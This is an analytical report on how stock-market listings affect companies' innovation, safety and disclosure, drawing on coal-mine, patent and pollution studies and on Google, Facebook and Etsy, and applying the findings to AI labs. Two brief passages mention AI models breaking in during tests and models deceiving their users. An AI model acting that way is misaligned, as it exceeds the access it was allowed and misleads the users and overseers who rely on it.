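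The gap is divided by a fifth because the market changed the outcome for only a fifth of the companies, and the whole gap must come from them. If patents at companies that stayed private averaged 10 citations, listing would have cut that figure by 40%. Dividing by a fifth also multiplies any error in the gap by five, so the method needs a lot of companies.

The estimate also depends on the Nasdaq's movements in those two months having no other effect on patents years later. That is plausible but not certain. For example, a slump might make it harder for a company that withdrew to raise money privately, which would hurt its research. In that case the true harm from listing would be larger than the estimate.

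### Less ambitious research

Bernstein's *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), a shorter account of the study for policymakers, covers almost 2,000 technology companies and about 45,000 patents. He measured a patent's quality by how often it was cited, because a patent that many later inventors build on is probably more important. Over the five years after listing, the average quality of a company's patents fell by about 40% compared with companies that stayed private. The number of patents held steady, but they drew on fewer kinds of technology.

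Quality fell partly because inventors left. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company if it listed, and those who left were likely to start new ventures. But the quality of work by inventors who stayed also fell by 48%, and new recruits did only about as well as those who stayed. Listed companies made up for some of this by buying other firms. Acquisitions supplied roughly 30% of their patents over five years, and the acquired patents were better than those the companies produced themselves.

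Bernstein checked whether quality fell because listed companies had turned from inventing products to selling them. He found the same decline at the largest companies, which could afford to do both, and at software companies, which can bring an invention to market fairly cheaply. It even appeared at companies that told investors they were listing to pay for research. Pressure from investors fits the evidence better. Quality fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a safer job. Companies choose their own chairs, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

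Research on new products has had similar results. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) summarises a study by the marketing researchers Simone Wies and Christine Moorman, who found that companies launched more products, in more varieties, after listing, but the products were less groundbreaking.

Other patent studies have had different results. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found in 2017 that in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones. AI labs depend on outside finance more than almost any other business, so this result may apply to them better than Bernstein's. However, it relied mainly on matching similar companies, which makes it harder to rule out the influence of other differences between them. Lin William Cong and Sabrina Howell studied China, where the government has suspended all new listings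 several times. Companies waiting to list during a suspension patented less, and the effect lasted for years after they listed. These results show that uncertainty about funding can damage research, but they are less informative about the effects of being a listed company.

In *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein also warned against concluding that listings are bad for innovation overall. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to start companies, and inventors who leave may do more good elsewhere.

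Less ambitious research at an AI lab could make the public either safer or less safe. The danger might fall if a lab gave up a risky attempt at self-improving AI to work on a better coding assistant, but it might rise if the lab gave up a slow project to understand what goes on inside its models. Both changes would probably appear in data like Bernstein's as a drop in citations.

### Who leaves after a listing

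Patent data cover only the employees named on patents. *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020) uses Bernstein's method and links companies that had filed to list with US Census records of where their staff worked. Completing the listing raised the rate at which employees left for key jobs at start-ups by more than five percentage points. The increase was largest at high-tech companies and among younger and better-paid staff. The companies did not hire noticeably more people from start-ups to make up for these departures.

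The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Only 2.3% of employees at companies that filed left for such jobs within three years, and most companies that file go on to list, so an effect of five percentage points can't apply to all of them. The estimate applies to companies whose plans depended on the market in those two months, and it may be imprecise even for them. It also relies on the same assumption about the Nasdaq as Bernstein's study, so both results are in doubt if that assumption is wrong.

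Babina and colleagues also found that a completed listing raised employment by more than 22% a year for three years, with the fastest growth outside the company's main industry. At Anthropic, such departures and hiring would affect votes as well as research, because employees hold the Class E stock that can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the people who joined early for the mission leave rich and a larger group of newcomers replaces them, the company could make different decisions under the same charter.

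AI researchers may have less reason to wait for a listing before they leave. OpenAI's staff could sell shares privately in 2024, and rival labs have long competed for each other's staff. Some departures of the kind that followed listings in other industries may therefore have happened already.

### Pollution and private investment funds

Greenhouse gas emissions are closer to what worries critics of AI labs than citations or staff turnover, which mainly matter to the company itself, because nearly all of the harm from emissions falls on other people. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) uses US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records from 2007 to 2016 to compare listed companies with independent private companies and with private companies backed by private investment funds.

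In the EPA's broader reporting programme, independent private companies emitted about 33% less than comparable listed companies. Among the largest emitters, they emitted 72% less. They were also less likely to incur EPA penalties. Companies backed by investment funds did not differ clearly from listed companies.

OpenAI, and Anthropic before November, look much more like the fund-backed group. If the result applied to AI labs, a lab would have changed when it first took money from investors who wanted a return, and the listing would change little more. Labs weakened their safety commitments while they were still private, which fits this pattern.

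However, only 2.3% of the companies with emissions data had fund backing, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the funds were private equity firms, which usually buy whole companies, while venture funds and cloud companies have bought minority stakes in AI labs. The independent group is also a poor comparison for AI labs because many of the private energy companies in it were cooperatives, owned by customers who may live near the source of the emissions.

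Shive and Forster adjusted for industry, state, year, size and debt, and in one test matched each private company with a listed company of similar size in the same industry. These adjustments matter a great deal, because in the raw figures listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private ones. Because the study relied on adjustments rather than a natural experiment, its result is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence that ownership caused it.

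Listed companies with larger boards and more mutual fund shareholders had lower emissions, while those whose share prices reacted more strongly to profit surprises had higher ones. Common takeover defences made no difference to emissions. If the same is true of AI companies, overseeing managers may benefit the public more than protecting them from hostile takeovers.

### Coal mines that changed owners

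On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's publicly traded owner, Massey Energy, had greatly increased output per hour over the previous two years. Over the same period, inspectors recorded nearly 1,700 safety violations there and fined the company just over $3 million, or less than $2,000 per violation. An independent investigation concluded that Massey had put production ahead of its workers' safety.

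Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, studied how coal mines' productivity and safety change under listed owners. US regulators inspect every underground coal mine at least four times a year, so they could follow the same mine before and after its owner went public or sold it to a listed company. The data cover 5,332 mines. When a mine passed from a private company to a listed one, output per hour rose about 11% and safety violations rose 33%. Both increases began in the year of the change and lasted at least five years.

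Chen and Wittry blame the way companies pay managers. When ownership is spread among many small shareholders, nobody has much reason to watch the managers closely, so companies rely more on bonuses. Suppose the manager of a mine gets $1 million for high output and nothing otherwise. If the mine runs normally, it has a 40% chance of high output, a 40% chance of low output and a 20% chance of none. Running it harder by skipping maintenance turns every low result into a high one, which raises the manager's chance of a bonus from 40% to 80%.

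Expected bonus from running normally = 40% × $1 million = $400,000

Expected bonus from running hard = 80% × $1 million = $800,000

If the company paid the same $1 million for any output, the manager would expect $800,000 with or without maintenance and have no reason to skip it. Owners still prefer the first contract when they can't see how hard a manager works, because high output is the best evidence of effort. Owners also pay only part of the cost of accidents.

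The evidence fits this account fairly well. The increases occurred only at companies that paid bonuses and at those where managers and directors held less than 25% of the shares soon after listing. Independent boards, committed long-term shareholders, strong unions and frequent inspections all reduced the effect. But only 34 companies went public during the sample period, a small number to divide into so many groups.

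Chen and Wittry used a political decision to get closer to a natural experiment. In 2015 California and Norway told two large public funds, CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, to sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. The order did not cover companies that mined coal for making steel. Both funds were known for monitoring managers closely. After they sold, output and violations rose at the power-station coal companies but not at the others, and the profit targets for managers' bonuses rose by 60%.

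The two funds together had held only about 1% of the average company, so the large effect of their departure is surprising. Producers of power-station coal were also losing customers to cheap natural gas, which may have pushed them to cut corners. Every company affected was already listed, so the episode is evidence about losing watchful shareholders, which can happen long after a listing.

An earlier study of the same industry, *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), found that violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57% under listed owners, with no sign of more reckless behaviour. Chen and Wittry also found an increase, but in their study the more dangerous violations rose more (45%) than the less dangerous ones (29%). The two studies share an author and most of their data, so this disagreement is a reason not to rely on the details.

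Gilje and Wittry also found that the whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. In a bad year, shareholders can't easily tell an unlucky manager from a poor one, so managers have more reason to push for extra production. An AI lab whose shares are rising might therefore show little sign of pressure. The signs would be easier to see in a slump, or in a period of flat revenue like OpenAI's this autumn.

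### Injuries, profit forecasts and newspapers

Analysts also publish quarterly profit forecasts for listed companies. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat these forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had also given employees more work and cut discretionary spending.

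High demand can't fully explain this, because companies that beat their forecasts easily should have been the busiest, and they had fewer injuries. Stein's theory of short-term pressure would predict this pattern. Still, companies don't land near a forecast at random, and the study covered only listed companies, so it can't show that they would have been safer if privately owned.

Evidence from many industries suggests the opposite. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The raw rates in the paper's online appendix were 8.39 injuries per 100 full-time workers at listed companies and 9.10 at private ones, a gap of about 8%.

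Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to outside attention. Newspapers wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators gave those companies more surprise inspections and larger penalties. When a local newspaper closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that press coverage had made listed companies more careful. Claire Liang told Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that journalists and regulators can't watch everyone, so it makes sense for them to focus on more visible companies.

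The results from coal mines may differ because the law requires regular inspections of every mine. Chen and Wittry found no clear difference in how closely regulators watched listed and private owners. A coal company that lists therefore faces pressure from shareholders without much extra scrutiny from regulators. For a company whose warehouses or factories are seldom inspected, publicity becomes a greater risk after listing.

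AI labs don't fit either case well. Few inspectors have a legal right to examine their models, so publicity is valuable. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the most closely watched companies in the world before they filed to list. Extra attention would probably make more difference at a lab that few journalists cover.

Gilje and Wittry cite work by Jonathan Cohn and colleagues, who found that workplaces became safer after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. A financial investor that owns a whole company may therefore look after safety better than scattered shareholders do, perhaps because accidents reduce the price at which it can sell the company.

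### Putting safety records in financial reports

After the Upper Big Branch mine disaster, Congress required companies that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the same records were already available on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at these companies' mines, relative to mines whose owners were not subject to the requirement. Workers at the affected mines also produced slightly less per hour, which suggests that the mines had changed how they operated.

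The timing is a problem for this study, because the law passed only three months after the explosion. Massey was a listed company, so other listed owners may have become more careful out of fear of a similar disaster. The result also doesn't contradict the finding that listed owners run more dangerous mines. As a rough illustration, suppose violations rise 33% when a mine's owner goes public and then fall 11% because of the reporting rule:

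Violations compared with private ownership = 1.33 × 0.89 ≈ 1.18

The mine would still have 18% more violations than it did under its private owner. The 18% is only an illustration, because the two figures behind it come from different samples, but it shows how disclosure could reduce violations without cancelling the effect of a listing.

This study is the most useful one for people writing AI rules, because it tests a requirement that lawmakers could copy. It suggests that repeating known facts in a document that investors read can change behaviour, perhaps because directors have to sign it. Much of what Anthropic told investors about its models was also already public. But Anthropic chose its own words, while mine owners had to report figures that an inspector had recorded in the same way at every mine. No regulator produces a comparable safety record for AI models that a lab could include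 in its annual report.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

The new listings are far outside the range of these studies. Bernstein reported that American technology companies had raised more than $250 billion by going public since 1980. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about two-thirds of that in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Bernstein's estimate of the effect of going public also describes companies that two bad months on the Nasdaq could stop from listing. Anthropic probably wasn't one of them, since its shares opened 34% above the offering price.

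Founder control could weaken the effects. Bernstein found a smaller decline where chief executives had more secure jobs, and outside shareholders can't remove the leaders of Anthropic or SpaceX. The coal studies are harder to apply to Anthropic. Its seven founders own only about a tenth of the company, a stake that would group them with the managers whose mines got worse, but they also control the general vote, which few of those managers did.

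Governance also depends on who buys the shares. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs*, Chen and Wittry warn that oversight can weaken as index funds and other passive investors own more of a company. Their warning contradicts the hope that such funds will vote for caution because they own the whole market.

Researchers would also need something to count. The table suggests the nearest AI equivalent for each outcome in these studies.

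| Outcome in other industries | Nearest equivalent at an AI lab | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to patents | Citations to the lab's published research | Labs keep much of their best work secret |
| Staff leaving for start-ups | Safety researchers leaving | Teams are small, and many left before any listing |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Emissions from data centres | Suppliers run many of the data centres |
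| Mine-safety violations | Breaches of the lab's safety framework | The lab writes the rules and mostly checks itself |
| Workplace injuries | Safety incidents reported to a state | Legal definitions are narrow and reports are confidential |

The harm that worries people most would be almost impossible to study this way. Inspectors cited the average coal mine for 52 violations a year, so a 33% rise was easy to detect. Suppose instead that each of five AI labs has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that listing raises the chance by a third, to 1.33%. After 20 years:

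Chance of no catastrophe if the labs stay private = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Chance of no catastrophe if they all list = 0.9867¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Two decades without a catastrophe would be quite likely whether or not listing had made the labs more dangerous, so they would be very weak evidence either way. Researchers would have to study smaller failures instead, as they do in mining. But coal regulators can use decades of data on deaths to learn which violations matter, and Chen and Wittry could confirm that only the violations inspectors rated most dangerous were associated with fatal accidents. AI labs have had break-ins during tests and models that deceived their users, but no catastrophe from which researchers could learn which of these failures are warning signs.

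## How Google, Facebook and Etsy changed after listing

Few of the companies in those studies had told investors that they might put a mission ahead of profit. Google told investors this when it listed in 2004, as did Facebook in 2012 and Etsy in 2015. All three then had public shareholders for years, so we can see which of their promises lasted. We can't infer the typical effects of a listing from three famous companies, but their filings and court cases give unusual detail about what managers knew and told investors.

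### What Google promised in 2004

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in the *Founders' IPO Letter*, included in the company's prospectus, that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. They refused to forecast quarterly profits and said they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. They also wrote that Google labelled its advertisements clearly and took no payment for search results or for inclusion in them.

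The founders protected these plans with multi-class shares that gave existing holders ten votes a share and the public one. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes after the listing, and executives and directors as a group would have 61.4%. Gordon Eubanks, who had taken the software company Symantec public, told the Sun Journal (2004) that Google would still have to think about "predictable quarterly results".

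Google never started giving quarterly forecasts. Ten years later, Fortune's *Google still an unconventional company* (2014) judged that Page was still focused on the long term and not worrying too much about quarterly pressure. The votes helped. Share counts in Google's *Form 10-K* (2013) imply that the ten-vote shares were about 19% of the stock but carried most of the votes:

Votes of the ten-vote class = 62.2 million × 10 = 622 million

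Votes of the one-vote class = 267.5 million

Ten-vote class's share = 622 ÷ 889.5 ≈ 70%

In 2014 Google added a third class of shares, which carried no votes. It could use these shares to pay staff and buy companies without weakening the founders' control.

### The Playboy interview

Page and Brin gave an interview to Playboy in April 2004, just before Google filed its S-1. The magazine published it in August, days before the shares began trading, when the quiet-period rules still applied. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its filing as an appendix, along with three corrections and a new risk factor, according to *Google to Playboy* (2004). CBS News reported that Google denied breaking the law but warned that it might have to buy back the shares it sold if a court disagreed.

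The SEC did not delay the listing and in January 2005 decided to take no action over the interview, according to UPI (2005). By then the shares had more than doubled from their $85 offering price, so few buyers would have wanted their money back. The case suggests that a slip in the quiet period can do a company little harm if it puts the remarks into its filing and its shares do well. But it also shows why lawyers tell executives to avoid interviews, since Google had to publicly correct its founders a week before selling shares.

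The same month, Google settled a case about its conduct as a private company. Between 2002 and 2004 it had given employees more than $80 million of stock options without registering them or providing the financial information the law required. According to Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, the SEC found that Google considered disclosure "strategically disadvantageous" because the figures might leak to competitors. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its listing required it to publish the accounts it had withheld from its own staff.

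### Advertising and disclosure at Google

Google was already an advertising company before it listed. Its founders had written in a 1998 research paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, but they started selling ads two years later. By the time of the S-1, ads brought in about 95% of revenue, according to InternetNews' *Google Files For $2.7B Public Offering*. Ads were still 89% of revenue in 2014, although total revenue had grown from $3.2 billion to $66 billion.

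Google changed how it separated ads from search results. In 2012 it replaced its free product search with Google Shopping, which showed only products whose sellers had paid. It labelled these listings as sponsored, but charging for inclusion was hard to reconcile with the founders' letter. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned search companies that their ads had become harder to tell from ordinary results. The next year Google removed the coloured background behind its ads and left a small yellow label.

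Investors could not have forced these changes on founders who controlled the vote. A private company that relied on advertising would also have earned more by making ads less obvious, especially on small phone screens. Still, there is a pattern to which promises lasted. Google kept spending on long-term projects, which could eventually reward shareholders, but loosened a restriction that protected users at shareholders' expense. OpenAI's promises about advertising in ChatGPT also protect users at shareholders' expense.

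Google was still not very open with investors after it listed. IR Impact's *Google keeps you guessing* (2008) reported that investors lacked the hard data that other companies provided, although Google had recently become more attentive and had held its first analyst day in over two years. Google bought YouTube in 2006 but did not publish the site's revenue until 2020, when it had reached $15 billion a year.

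### The Google+ flaw

In March 2018 Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had let outside developers collect private details from users' profiles since 2015. Ikuta (2021), writing for a federal appeals court in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, described what followed, based on the shareholders' allegations. Google kept only two weeks of activity logs, so it could only estimate how many people the flaw had exposed, and its estimate was in the hundreds of thousands. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Facebook was then in the middle of its own data scandal. Pichai allegedly approved a plan to keep the flaw secret.

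Google's parent company, Alphabet, stated in quarterly reports filed in April and July that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors, which warned that a security failure could harm the business. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo on October 8, and Google announced the same day that it would close Google+ to consumers. Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days, but $53 of that came on October 10, when the whole market dropped sharply.

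Rhode Island, whose pension fund owned Alphabet shares, led a lawsuit. A judge dismissed it in 2020, but the appeals court revived it the next year. Alphabet had argued that it had nothing to disclose because it had already fixed the flaw. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Ikuta rejected this, reasoning that Google's business depends on trust and that a three-year failure still mattered after the repair. An AI lab that fixes a dangerous fault before its next filing can't assume that the fault no longer matters to investors.

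The court let the shareholders pursue only the two statements in the quarterly reports, ruling that ten others were not misleading enough to support a claim. Alphabet agreed in February 2024 to pay $350 million without admitting liability, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement that September (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2024). The payment was less than two days of Alphabet's 2023 profit. Before legal fees, it came to about $3 for each of the estimated 113.9 million affected shares, which had traded at more than $1,000.

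Google+ users had settled their own case in 2020 for $7.5 million, according to The Star's *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit* (2024). The shareholders' $350 million settlement was about 47 times as large as the one for people whose data Google had exposed. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse, which may partly explain the smaller payment. But securities law compensates investors for misleading reports, so people harmed by the underlying problem have to rely on other laws.

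### Facebook and the move to phones

Mark Zuckerberg also wrote a letter for Facebook's prospectus, in 2012. He told investors that Facebook was not originally created to be a company and that it made money to build better services. He kept more than half of the shareholder votes.

More than 425 million people were using Facebook on phones each month, but the company earned almost nothing from them. Its shares listed at $38 in May 2012 and fell below $18 by September. Facebook put ads into the main feed on phones, and by the end of 2013 those ads brought in more than half of its advertising revenue. Advertising overall grew from 85% of revenue in 2011 to about 98% in 2018.

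The falling share price probably made mobile ads more urgent, but Facebook had announced them in February 2012, before it listed. Its users were moving to phones, and it would have needed to earn money from them there even if it had stayed private. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is private, yet more than a dozen American attorneys general sued TikTok in 2024 for allegedly designing its app to keep young people hooked, much as other states had accused Facebook's owner of doing. The business model seems able to produce this behaviour without a stock market listing.

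### The SEC's case against Facebook

The SEC's 2019 case began with an academic researcher's personality quiz. About 270,000 people took it through a Facebook app, which also collected data about their friends. The researcher sold the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and eventually gave it data on about 30 million Americans. Facebook's rules prohibited the sale.

The table follows the account in the complaint by the SEC (2019).

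| Date | What Facebook knew | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The researcher and the firm confirm that he passed on personality scores | It is "carefully investigating" a newspaper report |
| January 2016 | It has told both to delete the data | Users' data "may be improperly accessed", in its annual report |
| June 2016 | The researcher admits he also passed on names, birthdays and the pages people had liked | Similar warnings in each later report |
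| March 2017 | No change | Its investigation has found nothing that "suggests wrongdoing" |
| March 16, 2018 | Two newspapers are about to publish the story | It learned of the violation in 2015 |

The SEC argued that Facebook had itself treated misuse of data as important, because it had told investors since its listing that such misuse could damage the business. According to the SEC, Facebook knew of a large case by early 2016, so warning after that only that misuse might happen gave the false impression that none had.

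The SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors, because the provisions it used cover negligence. More than 30 employees knew about the violation, including senior managers in the legal, policy and communications groups. Some of them attended the quarterly meetings where Facebook decided what to disclose, but nobody raised it. The staff who policed app developers never saw the draft warnings about them, and Facebook did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers. The SEC treated having no system for passing on this information as a separate violation.

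At an AI lab, too, the people who see a model fail a safety test may have no part in writing the quarterly report. The Facebook case gives a listed lab a legal reason to put them in touch with the people who write it.

Facebook's shares fell about 14% in the week after it admitted what it had known, while the wider market fell about 6%. It paid the SEC $100 million, roughly 16 hours of its 2018 revenue. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's claims (Fry, 2019, *Facebook Fined Again*). In the same affair, the FTC fined it $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order, a penalty that did not depend on Facebook being listed.

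The weakness that the researcher used existed before the listing, as Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends for years before it listed in 2012. It announced the end of this permission in April 2014. The listing mattered more for what followed, because it gave Facebook a duty to describe the misuse accurately, a duty that Facebook failed to meet for two years.

### Haugen's documents and the shareholder lawsuits

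Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. According to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, the law firm BLB&G's account of its own case, she also filed eight complaints with the SEC, and CBS News published them the day after she revealed her identity on television. Much of her evidence concerned harm to teenagers and the spread of divisive content, but her complaints focused on the company misleading investors. No American regulator had general authority over the safety of social media, so securities law gave her one of the few official ways to complain.

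An Ohio pension fund led a lawsuit that challenged 60 statements by Facebook, now called Meta. In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed claims over general reassurances, such as an executive's remark that Meta did more than anyone else in the industry on safety and security. The judge considered such statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Claims about specific statements were more likely to survive. Courthouse News reported that the surviving claims mainly concerned Instagram's effects on children, because the shareholders had pointed to internal research that contradicted what executives said. No court has yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

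An AI lab risks little by telling investors that it takes safety very seriously. But if it says a model passed a particular test, someone can check the claim and sue if it is false, so its lawyers have another reason to prefer vague wording.

Facebook's shareholders have also waited years for a result in court. Investors sued over Cambridge Analytica in 2018, and a judge dismissed the case three times before an appeals court revived part of it in 2023 (BLB&G, *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*). The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it two weeks later in a one-line order, without deciding how far a company must go in disclosing that a risk has already happened (Coyne, *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2025). In August 2026 the investors were still asking a judge to let them sue as a group (MLex, *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook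 securities litigation*, 2026).

Other shareholders sued Meta's directors on the company's behalf for failing to prevent the privacy violations. They originally sought at least $7 billion but settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurers will pay the settlement. Meta also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, as Outlook Business's *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reported. Small shareholders at SpaceX would struggle to bring either kind of case because of its arbitration clause and Texas law.

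### Etsy, which had no controlling founder

Etsy runs an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. In 2012, the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. When Etsy listed in April 2015, its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, wrote a letter that followed Google's in form and content, including its refusal to give regular quarterly forecasts, according to Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today*. Unlike Google, Etsy gave each share one vote, and no founder controlled the company.

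Etsy's shares closed at $30 on their first day of trading and were worth about $11 two years later. Growth in the value of goods sold had slowed from 43% in 2014 to about 14%, and Etsy had lost money in each of its first two years as a listed company. On May 2, 2017, the investment firm Black-and-White Capital, which owned only about 2% of the shares, publicly demanded lower costs and a review that could lead to a sale. Etsy announced the same day that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Dickerson as chief executive. Larger investment firms soon disclosed stakes, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff that year.

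Etsy then gave up its B Corp certification. B Lab required companies like Etsy to become public benefit corporations by a deadline, which would have needed a shareholder vote. In November 2017 Etsy announced that it would not convert. In 2018 it raised its fee on sellers' transactions from 3.5% to 5%. Its shares had more than quadrupled by the end of that year.

Some of this would probably have happened without a listing. Etsy's costs were high for its growth, and Amazon had opened a rival marketplace for handmade goods. Private investors might also have replaced the chief executive. Etsy had already loosened its interpretation of its mission in 2013, when it started letting sellers use outside manufacturers. But an unhappy investor could not have bought 2% of a private Etsy without finding a willing seller and often getting the company's approval. The listing made this pressure possible,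 and it was hard to resist because each share carried only one vote.

Kickstarter, another Brooklyn internet company with a social mission, became a public benefit corporation five months after Etsy listed, and it kept its legal mission. Its founders said they did not want to sell it or take it public. This is only one comparison, and Kickstarter's founders stayed private partly because they already cared more about the mission, so it can't prove that the listing changed Etsy. Etsy also kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 it started paying to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' deliveries.

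### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Google's founders wrote that the company would be better served by doing good "even if we forgo some short term gains", which is similar to how Anthropic's leaders describe their mission. But Anthropic and OpenAI have made their missions a legal duty of their directors, which Google, Facebook and Etsy did not do.

The comparison is also useful because of founder control. Anthropic and SpaceX have protected their founders from the kind of investors who changed Etsy. They have much less protection against what happened at Google and Facebook, which kept bad news from the public even though their founders could ignore shareholders' votes. Neither Google nor Facebook had anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees might ask questions that a founder's own board would not. Like Google and Facebook, AI companies can also harm outsiders,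 and the harm could be worse because people can't opt out of a cyberattack that uses an AI model, as they could mostly avoid Google+ by not joining it.

The comparison with Anthropic is much weaker on money. Google told investors in 2004 that it had adequate cash and generated more from its business, and Facebook made a profit of $1 billion the year before it listed. Serving another search or page cost them very little. Their founders could disregard investors partly because the companies didn't need much of their money. Anthropic still has to find most of the money for its computing commitments, so its founders may have to listen to investors who can't outvote them. But it has less reason than Facebook had to hold people's attention, because it earns most of its money from usage charges.

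AI labs also face laws that the platforms did not. In 2018, no general federal law required Google to tell American users about the Google+ flaw. California's SB 53 would not normally cover a leak of ordinary user data either, but it does require labs to report serious accidents to the state, so a lab that hid one would be deceiving the state government as well as its shareholders.

Finally, Google and Facebook reassured people about their products, while AI companies warn that theirs could cause a catastrophe. A lab that admits the general danger could still hide a particular failure. Newspapers forced Google and Facebook to disclose their failures, but Anthropic reported its models' break-ins itself, before it listed. That is a better start, although it is too early to judge how long it will last. Facebook first misled investors about Cambridge Analytica more than three years after listing,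 and Google kept quiet about Google+ almost fourteen years after its own listing.
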